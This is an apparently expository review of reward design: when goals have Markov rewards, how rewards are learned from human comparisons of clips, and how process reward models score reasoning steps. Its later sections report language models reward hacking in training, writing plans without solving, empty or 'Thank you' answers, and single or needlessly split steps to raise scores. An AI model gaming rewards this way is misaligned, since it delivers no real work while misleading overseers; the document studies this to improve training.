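For any finite environment, a designer can check whether a reward exists that fits a given set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues' method first computes how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. It then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than any other policy that differs from one of them in a single action. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve efficiently. They tested the method on random sets of acceptable policies in small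 environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose goals at random, so these results are little guide to how often they will run into the problem.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write the goal as a Markov reward, even if it would be easy to do so for each environment separately.

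### Objectives with different discount rates

The past can become relevant even if every objective has a Markov reward of its own. In Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, somebody chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, so play matters mostly today. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

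| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same result every day, so the person plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is unavoidable under a few attractive conditions. The first two are that each objective and their combination satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that today's preferences about tomorrow match the preferences held tomorrow. The others are that the combination ranks two options equally whenever every objective does, and that each objective has some influence on the combination. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate values.

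Suppose two plans start tomorrow and, judged tomorrow, differ by P in the value of play and by W in the value of work. With weights p and w, they differ today by 0.5pP + 0.9wW. If the combination has a single discount factor γ, this must equal γ(pP + wW). But γ must be 0.5 if the plans differ only in play and 0.9 if they differ only in work, so no single factor works for all plans.

The contradiction disappears if the weights can depend on the past. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step:

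| Steps taken | Weight of play | Weight of work | Play relative to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 17% |

On the second day, starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person goes to work as planned. The agent has to remember only one extra number for each objective, rather than its entire history.

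If the discount factors are fixed, the weights in the table depend only on how many steps have passed, not on what happened in them, so it is enough to track the number of steps. Today's value of a plan is a sum with one term per day, and what a day of work adds to it doesn't depend on how the person spends the other days. These preferences violate the condition Koopmans called stationarity, under which delaying two plans equally never changes their order. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that preferences remain consistent over time only if the discount shrinks by the same factor at every step. An equal mixture of the two discounts here shrinks by a factor of 0.70 in the first step and 0.76 in the second.

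Consistency requires the person's preferences on the first day to govern every later day. After 30 days, play has only about 2 hundred-millionths of the weight of work, although the person would enjoy a day off as much as ever. Pitis therefore suggests letting the influence of earlier weights fade. In one example, the person gradually comes to value a day of play only if it follows nine days without any. Under full consistency, the person plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. If the old weights keep 90 per cent of their influence at each step, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan gives later preferences some influence and is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, about 3 per cent less.

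### Goals that more memory cannot rescue

Memory helps with the fifth axiom, but some goals violate one of the other four. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on some average can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Plan A delivers 5 and breaks 1, and plan B delivers 9 and breaks 2, so only A is allowed. Plan C delivers 4 and breaks none. An equal mixture of A and C delivers 4.5 on average and breaks 0.5, while an equal mixture of B and C delivers 6.5 and breaks 1. Both mixtures are allowed, so the one with B is better, which reverses the original order even though A and B were mixed with the same third plan.

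Risk aversion is a harder case to diagnose. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and we score its policy by the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total 1 every time, for a score of 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and propose enlarging the state. If the state includes the first reward, a Markov reward can lead the agent to the best policy. But the score also violates independence. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0, yet an even chance of either scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. An expected sum of rewards cannot reproduce that ranking of gambles, however much memory the state includes.

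*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks that involve several objectives or sensitivity to risk. The completeness axiom is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable, while anyone who writes down a reward has to put them on one scale. The paper recommends that designers learn what the five axioms require before relying on a reward.

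*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) weakens the independence axiom by applying it only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The weaker axiom permits the common training method of giving agents a bonus for acting unpredictably, which would conflict with the full axiom.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the assumption of continuity, so rewards become lists of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. The step-by-step structure remains, because the value of a history is still the reward for its first step plus a transformed value of the rest. With safety in mind, they make the first number the chance of a disaster and the second ordinary reward. The agent then considers ordinary reward only when choosing between options with equal risk. Because no reward can make up for the slightest extra risk,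 a delivery robot that is perfectly safe in its depot would never leave it if going out were at all dangerous.

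## Reward learned from comparisons of short clips

A designer may know that a goal has a Markov reward and still be unable to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it isn't clear which sensor readings should earn a reward. But most people can tell which of two attempts looks better. Earlier researchers had trained agents on such comparisons in small problems. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks and non-expert judges.

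### Fitting rewards to choices

Three processes run at the same time. An agent acts and trains to maximize its predicted reward. The system selects pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them. A neural network then adjusts its rewards for single steps until they predict these choices as well as possible. If rₜ is the reward for step t, a clip with k steps has the score

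S = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k.

The Bradley–Terry model then turns the difference between two clips' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Each clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. People judge only whole clips, and the sum provides a rule for dividing each judgment among the steps. If the steps of clip A earn 1, 0 and 2 and those of clip B earn 1, 1 and 0, the totals are 3 and 2, and the model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time, whatever the order of A's steps.

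Christiano and colleagues note that leaving a discount out of the formula amounts to assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip, and that discounting would also be reasonable. They add that the reward could depend on everything the agent has observed so far. In their experiments with Atari games, it depends on the last four frames.

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. A hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the robotics tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons to get the same result. So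 adding up rewards moment by moment works well enough for many physical movements, although one moment has little time to change the value of another in a clip of one or two seconds.

### A cup that ends upright

Suppose a judge cares only whether a cup is upright (U) or fallen (F) at the end of a clip, and prefers the two-frame clip F,U to U,F. If a clip's reward is the sum of its frames' individual rewards, both clips earn r(U) + r(F), so they tie despite the judge's preference.

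Giving rewards to pairs of successive frames solves this problem, because a two-frame clip contains only one pair, which can have any reward. For example, a pair could earn 1 if its second frame is upright and 0 otherwise. Three-frame clips are still a problem:

| Clip | Judge's verdict | Reward on single frames | Reward on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U,F | Bad | 1 | 0 |
| F,U | Good | 1 | 1 |
| F,U,F | Bad | 1 | 1 |
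| F,F,U | Good | 1 | 1 |

Choosing different rewards for pairs would not help. The judge is indifferent between U,F and F,F because both end badly, so these two pairs must have the same reward. The total reward is r(F,U) + r(U,F) for the clip F,U,F and r(F,F) + r(F,U) for F,F,U, so the two totals are equal. Longer windows fail in the same way on longer clips. Rewards on four successive frames can match every judgment about four-frame clips, but not every judgment about five-frame clips.

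This judge's ranking is still additive in the sense defined in the opening section, because a weight of 1 on the last frame and 0 on every other frame reproduces it. But the summed comparison model also assumes that a frame earns the same reward wherever it comes in the clip, and the judge violates that assumption.

### The car beside the wall

People may have a good reason to care how a clip ends, because the task usually continues after it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a car. In the first, the car drives at high speed towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the car has not yet hit anything, but most people would surely prefer the second.

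Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. In a task without chance events,

regret = V(start) − [r₁ + … + r_k + V(end)],

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given state. With made-up numbers:

| Clip | Reward in the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
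| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The regret of a clip is the sum of the value lost through each action. Knox and colleagues therefore still assume that people judge a clip by adding, although they change the quantity being added.

To test the model, they taught people a delivery game in which a van loses 1 or 2 dollars per move, depending on the road surface, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Since the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate both the sum and the regret of any clip. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people:

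| Model | Prediction loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric average. Regret predicts better than the sum, but neither predicts individual choices well. There is stronger evidence for regret in another result. When Knox and colleagues held the difference between two clips' sums fixed at one or two dollars, people's choices still correlated with how much each clip improved the van's position. With small samples, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large samples both models did well, but some of the comparisons had been collected specifically to help the sum model. Without them, the sum model did worse than driving at random.

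The sum also has a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose each step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward raises the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. But each step now has a reward of 1, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model identifies the best policies if it has unlimited data and people choose by regret.

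### Forecasts that are wrong

The regret model assumes that judges know what the best possible behaviour is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that a system can infer the wrong reward if they don't. Suppose a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and a judge wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. The judge therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A system that has a correct model of the grid and assumes the judge has the same model will infer that the judge values the left edge for its own sake.

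Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

r₁ + … + r_k + V(end),

where V is now the judge's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The system learns both r and V from the choices, then trains the agent on r alone. In the treasure example, the mistaken belief ends up in V. A chess player who likes clips in which the opponent loses a queen may similarly care only about winning, and the system should learn a reward for winning, not for capturing queens.

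They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated judges who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls. From each judge's choices, the method recovered the same reward, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons of very short clips. That is a lot of comparisons for a grid with 25 cells, and no human judges took part. Marklund and Van Roy also work out whether a system with unlimited data would learn the right reward if it assumed the wrong model:

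| How people choose | System assumes the sum | System assumes regret | System assumes the sum plus V(end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| By the sum plus V(end) | No | No | Yes |

The last column is the best, partly because setting V to zero gives back the plain sum. But the method can fail for the judge with the cup. Setting r to 0 everywhere, V(U) to 1 and V(F) to 0 fits that judge's comparisons perfectly, and an agent trained on r alone then gets no reward for keeping the cup upright. Marklund and Van Roy's guarantee assumes that people care about the last frame only as a sign of what will follow.

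*SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise between the sum and regret, in which people forecast what the agent they are watching will do next. This requires them to understand that agent's behaviour, but not to know the best possible behaviour.

### Judges with a memory

A different explanation for the misfit is that the value of a step depends on earlier steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state hₜ, a running memory that each step updates. The score of a clip becomes

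r(s₁, a₁, h₁) + … + r(s_k, a_k, h_k),

where sₜ is the visible state and aₜ the action. The network learns both the rewards and how the memory changes. In one of their five tasks, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the visible state contains only its position. The plain sum predicted total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with between 0.36 and 0.49 for three networks with memory.

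A computer program supplied all the labels, which were scores for whole sequences instead of comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover such a memory if the judge has one, but it doesn't show that people have one. Early and colleagues say the memory could represent a fact about the world that is missing from the state, such as the key, or a feature of the judge's psychology, such as mood or the peak-end rule. The difference matters to a designer because an agent should know whether it has the key, but it probably shouldn't learn to arrange its mistakes so that people forget them.

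Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, go further. Their network, which is of the same general type as a language model, gives a clip the score

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_kr_k,

where each reward rₜ can depend on everything up to step t, and each weight wₜ can depend on the entire clip. The researchers themselves judged the clips, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. The average scores, on scales where higher is better, were:

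| Tasks | Task's own reward | Plain sum | Hidden-state rewards | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Handling objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The weights or the type of network must matter as well as memory, since hidden-state rewards barely beat the plain sum in the mazes and did worse at handling objects. The clearest evidence that memory helps is the double backflip. The hopping robot learned it from 300 comparisons using the Preference Transformer but not using the plain sum, because the reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned. A designer who foresaw this dependence could include the number of turns in the state, as in the previous section.

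A formula this flexible can fit any ranking of clips, because the last reward can depend on everything before it. The agent also doesn't maximize the score that Kim and colleagues fit to people's choices, because during training it receives the rewards rₜ without the weights. Suppose nine steps of a clip earn 1 each with a combined weight of 0.1, and a fall earns −2 with a weight of 0.9. The clip's weighted score is 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7, so people prefer a dull clip that scores 0. But the unweighted total is 9 − 2 = 7, so the agent prefers the clip with the fall.

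### Do people add?

People may value sequences non-additively, as the Preference Transformer allows, or they may add correctly but also count what they expect to happen next. Bewley and Lecue (2022) discuss both possibilities in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. They showed clips side by side in an endless loop, partly to reduce the influence of peaks and endings on memory. People can still judge a looping clip by what they expect the agent to do next, or by what it nearly did. Bewley and Lecue still use the sum, and say that its advantage is mathematical convenience rather than well-supported psychology.

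The evidence for forecasting is fairly good. In the delivery game, people responded to where a van ended up as well as to what it had earned. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues' judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent learned more from this feedback than from the game's own score. Marklund and Van Roy also cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards assign reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. This is much weaker evidence, because in those runs a program made the choices based only on the reward inside each clip.

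The Preference Transformer's success is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that people often disagreed with a program that chose the clip with the higher total reward. In their maze example, people had noticed which way the robot was heading, so they were forecasting where it would go rather than responding to an interaction between steps.

Better data could separate the two explanations. If both clips end in the same state, V(end) cancels, as Marklund and Van Roy point out. In their simulations, using only such pairs also made learning faster. Suppose a van can take two routes between the same two places. One has a roadblock and then a coin, and the other has the coin first. Both routes have the same total reward, start and end, so the sum, regret and the sum plus V(end) all predict a tie. If people consistently prefer the route with the roadblock first, forecasting can't be the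 reason.

People might still be adding up the steps, but giving later ones more weight. To rule this out, an experimenter could show clips with an early roadblock, a late one, both or neither, again with the same start and end, and estimate a score for each from people's choices. If a late roadblock lowers the score less when it follows an early one, the two interact in a way that no set of fixed weights can reproduce.

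Another test would tell half the judges that the grid wraps around, or that the task stops when the clip does. Judges who forecast what happens after the clip should then change their choices, even though the clips are the same, while judges who dislike bad endings should not. Knox and colleagues' results suggest that forecasting would explain much of the misfit in games with a clear goal. For a dance or a backflip, where the sequence itself is what matters, interactions seem more likely.

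### Corrections, evaluation and current practice

A person who stops a robot and corrects it also supplies a comparison. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. One version of the method requires only that the corrected path have a higher average value than the path the robot had planned, while another requires it to be better at each of 30 matching moments. The step-by-step version inferred the person's goal much more accurately, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.70. This suggests that judgments about whole paths contain too little information about where the robot went wrong. It isn't evidence against adding up value over time, because a path that is better at every moment also has a higher average.

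Wang and Fitzgerald also tried to predict when people would step in to correct the robot. Their predictions were off by 0.94 seconds on average with a model in which the value of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the correction, and by 1.11 seconds with a model inspired by the peak-end rule, in which value rises to a peak and then drops. Shuffling the order of the values made predictions worse for five of six models, so the order helps to predict when people object. But people who add up the values could also object once things have been getting worse for a while.

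Researchers who evaluate finished agents have begun to move away from single scores. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, reports that comparing agents by whether they succeed gives a tie on about 75 per cent of task instances, and comparing how far they get gives a tie on about 50 per cent. Diaz's methods also consider how quickly an agent makes progress, which reduces ties to about 35 per cent. One of them asks which agent reached each level of progress first. Suppose three agents reach three equally important levels after these numbers of steps:

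| Agent | One third done | Two thirds done | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 8 |

A beats B on two of three levels, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No score, including a sum, can reproduce this cycle. Diaz then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the average results over many tasks, which puts the agents back on a single scale.

The sum is still standard for *learning* rewards. *SP3O* (August 2026) reports that most work assumes people compare the undiscounted sums of rewards within clips, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes comparing total rewards as the usual method. Some recent systems discount the sum, including *CRED* (2026) and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026). *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based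 Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) asks people for the reasons behind their choices but still adds up a reward for each step. Since comparisons of clips don't determine those rewards uniquely, it favours rewards that are small and change little over time.

Other researchers keep the sum and change the comparisons. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people and designing the interface so that people judge clips the way the model assumes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories instead of clips. If two trajectories start in the same state and run until the task ends, and nothing is random, regret and the sum predict the same choice. But comparing whole trajectories makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with a small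 program that tracks which stages of a task the agent has completed, and learns history-dependent rewards from the program's choices.

Training language models, the best-known use of human comparisons, mostly avoids the sum over steps. Knox and colleagues note that the leading systems of 2019 to 2022 treated each comparison as covering a single step, so the sum had only one term.

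## Scoring a chain of reasoning step by step

A language model may write dozens of steps to solve a maths problem, and a single reward for the whole answer doesn't show which step was wrong. Developers therefore also use *process reward models*, which score every step. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines one as a function that takes a chain of k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1, each scoring whether a step is correct and follows from the previous ones. Some developers train these models on human judgments, which are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that PRM800K, the most widely used set, took 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems. Other developers score a step for training by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

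We have to combine the step scores into one number to compare whole solutions, and a sum is a doubtful choice because one false step can spoil a proof. Suppose a two-step proof is worth 1 if both steps are right and 0 otherwise. Correcting the second step adds 1 if the first step is right and nothing if it is wrong, so the interaction between the steps is 1. No sum of step scores can reproduce even the ranking of these proofs. The three flawed proofs tie, so correcting either step would have to add nothing to the sum, and the correct proof would then tie with them too.

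Some reward models give wrong steps negative scores. Suppose one chain has five steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, −0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has three steps with scores of 0.8 each. The sums are 2.8 and 2.4, so the chain with the error ranks higher. Ranking the chains by their lowest scores, −0.8 and 0.8, puts the sound chain first.

### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that developers were using the same step scores in two incompatible ways. To choose among several answers, they typically rated each answer by its lowest step score and picked the answer with the highest rating. To train a model, they added the step scores, as reinforcement learning normally does.

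In training, each step gets credit for the rewards from that step onwards. For the five-step chain, before subtracting a baseline and without discounting, the credits are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 (wrong) | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit, because good steps follow it. Under the minimum, the wrong step and the steps that led to it all get −0.8. Later steps get nothing, since they don't affect the minimum.

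Cheng and colleagues made this change without rewriting the training algorithm. They replaced each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

and added up the results as before. The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum approaches the minimum. The five-step chain scores −0.08 at T = 1 and −0.80 at T = 0.1, the value they used in training, while the three-step chain scores 0.8 at both. The algorithm still maximizes a sum, but each term now depends on every score in the chain.

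They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three base models on about 8,000 maths problems. For comparison, they also trained on *verifiable rewards*, which are 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A third version combined process rewards with verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, with the minimum in place of the sum, was:

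| Base model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Under the sum, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Under the minimum, models trained with process rewards reached the same accuracy as those trained with verifiable rewards in about 30 per cent as many steps.

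This is strong evidence against adding up raw step scores, but the table makes the minimum look somewhat better than it is. It shows only the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later collapse. The combination beats verifiable rewards by five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 4.5 of those points come from a single benchmark, AMC23.

### High scores without a solution

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to get high rewards without doing the task:

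- *Only thinking.* The model plans how to solve the problem but never does. In one example, it lists useful trigonometric identities and doesn't substitute any numbers. The sum encourages this because planning steps get high scores and attempts at a solution risk low ones.
- *One step.* The model writes its whole solution as one very long step. This comes from a baseline that penalizes answers with more steps.
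- *No steps.* The model writes "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score without knowing that nothing follows.

Taking the minimum fixes only the first problem. Cheng and colleagues prevented the second by computing the baseline per token (a word or piece of a word) instead of per step. The third appeared in all their experiments that used only process rewards, though much later than the collapse under the sum, at training step 270 in one run. The minimum can't prevent it, because adding a step can't raise a minimum. If "Thank you" scores 0.9, no solution written after it can raise the score. Cheng and colleagues recommend including the small share of verifiable rewards to address this.

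A later test, in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), was less encouraging. It used the same code and base models, with three runs per setting and two new reward models. With the reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels, training under the minimum still led to reward hacking in all three base models, in fewer than 50 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The trained models wrote empty or very short answers, which scored about 0.65. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't reliably help, and the hacking began earlier in the smallest model when they were added.

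The other reward model learned from the same solutions without human labels. With it, both Qwen2.5-Math models finished training with no sign of hacking. But after about 100 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step of a solution and stop. Asked for the constant c in the equation of a parabola through two given points, it wrote only that we start by using the two points, and scored 0.98.

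That answer contains no error, so it should get a high minimum. The minimum measures whether the steps are sound, but a proof also has to reach its conclusion. The choice of reward model seems to matter at least as much as the rule for combining its scores, since two reward models gave very different results under the same rule.

### What each rule assumes about errors

The rules are easiest to compare if each score is the probability that a step is right. Suppose two steps are each right with probability 0.9. The probability that both are right depends on how their errors are related:

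- If the errors never occur together, it is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- If the errors are independent, it is the product, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- If the errors always occur together, it is the minimum, 0.9.

The first calculation is a sum, but it adds up the chances of error instead of the scores. The two sums rank chains of equal length the same way but can rank chains of different lengths differently, because a step that is certainly right adds 1 to a sum of scores and nothing to a sum of errors. Subtracting 1 from each score turns the sum of scores into the negative of the sum of errors, just as a critical-level utilitarian subtracts a fixed amount from each life's welfare. In the opening example, the chain with the error then scores −2.2 and the sound chain −0.6, which is the right order. But 30 good steps at 0.9 each would score −3.0, worse than the chain with the error, and a model trained to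 maximize this sum would do best by writing as little as possible.

Ranking by the product is additive, since its logarithm is a sum. Ranking by the minimum is not, because improving one step makes no difference while another is worse. These examples show how the rules treat length:

| Rule | Four steps at 0.95 | Twenty steps at 0.98 | Four steps at 0.99, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.80 | 19.60 | 4.06 |
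| Average | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks a chain with an almost certain error above four good steps. Only the product ranks the four good steps first, which is correct if the scores are accurate and the errors independent, since the twenty steps have a 33 per cent chance of containing an error. The product also depends least on where one step ends and the next begins. Splitting a step at 0.95 into two at 0.975 barely changes the product, but raises the minimum of that part to 0.975 and roughly doubles its sum. In practice, scores are rarely that accurate, and small errors in them compound over a long chain. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which ranks solutions to problems with images, therefore uses the geometric mean, which adjusts the product for length but is still sensitive to one very bad step.

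Averaging step scores still lets a model raise its reward during training by changing the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that gave 40 per cent of the weight to the share of correct steps, and the model learned to break simple operations into many tiny steps. If three of four steps are correct, splitting each correct one into three raises the share from 75 to 90 per cent. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model learned to put the whole solution into one step. They had more success with a reward model that explains its judgment of each step and then gives a single verdict on the whole answer. Training on that verdict alone gave an average accuracy of 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for verifiable rewards. Such a reward model can account for any interaction between steps without anyone having to specify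 it.

For choosing among finished answers, the evidence doesn't favour one rule. According to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the team that created PRM800K found the minimum and the product about equally good. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) got slightly better results with the average but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. That is a reason to expect the minimum to do better, but it doesn't justify choosing the minimum when the average gets better results. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found the minimum clearly best for judging whether steps are valid, while averages were slightly better for judging whether they are redundant. This makes sense because a few redundant steps make a solution longer but not wrong.

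A compromise between the average and the minimum may work best. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of T = 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6, compared with 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula to train a process reward model from final answers alone, assuming that a chain is correct only if every step is. When they trained on only the highest predicted chance of error, the model gave useful scores only at the last step, where it could see the whole solution. Giving every step some weight solved this, and the resulting model located errors better on average than the other methods they tested that learn without human step labels. The best temperature depended on the model and the data.

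### Mistakes that the model corrects

A model that reasons at length often notices a mistake and fixes it. Suppose it makes an error that scores −0.8, remarks on it in a step that scores 0.9, and then replaces it with a step that scores 0.8:

| Chain | Scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Mistake, remark, correction | 0.9, −0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.8 |

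A chain that makes a mistake and fixes it scores slightly higher under the sum than one that never makes the mistake. Fixing the mistake doesn't raise the score under the minimum. The product has the same problem, since no later probability can make up for one close to zero. In training with the minimum, the correction also gets no credit, because it comes after the worst step.

The step scores are also less reliable in such cases. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models rated 98, 93 and 79 per cent of solutions without mistakes as correct, but only 88, 59 and 27 per cent of those with a corrected mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that stop at the first error. In their own data, a later step counts as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects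 the error or starts a sound new approach. They rank solutions by the score of the last step, so an earlier mistake doesn't count against a solution that recovers.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs a judge to mark a step incorrect even if later reasoning repairs it. That label is right for the step, but taking the minimum over all steps then gives the whole solution a low score. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) suggests a way to avoid this, because it replaces the wrong step in the chain with the corrected one. Taking the minimum over the remaining steps would give the corrected solution in the table a score of 0.8. Describing the chain this way is useful because a reader can usually tell which steps the model has withdrawn without first deciding how good the solution is.

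### Splitting one score over the text

When a step is scored by finishing the solution many times from that point, the score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from there. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that we shouldn't multiply these scores or take their minimum, because the last score already reflects all the earlier steps. If the chance is 0.8 after each of three steps, it is still 0.8 at the end, but multiplying the scores would give 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

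We can add up the *changes* in these chances, but we shouldn't add up the chances themselves. Suppose one solution has chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 after its five steps, and another has 0.6 after each of three. The chances add up to 2.1 and 1.8, so the worse solution scores higher. Starting from zero, the changes are 0.9, 0, −0.8, 0 and 0 for the first solution and 0.6, 0 and 0 for the second. They add up to 0.1 and 0.6, which are the final chances. If the estimates are accurate, steps that don't affect the outcome add nothing, so padding a solution with them doesn't raise its score.

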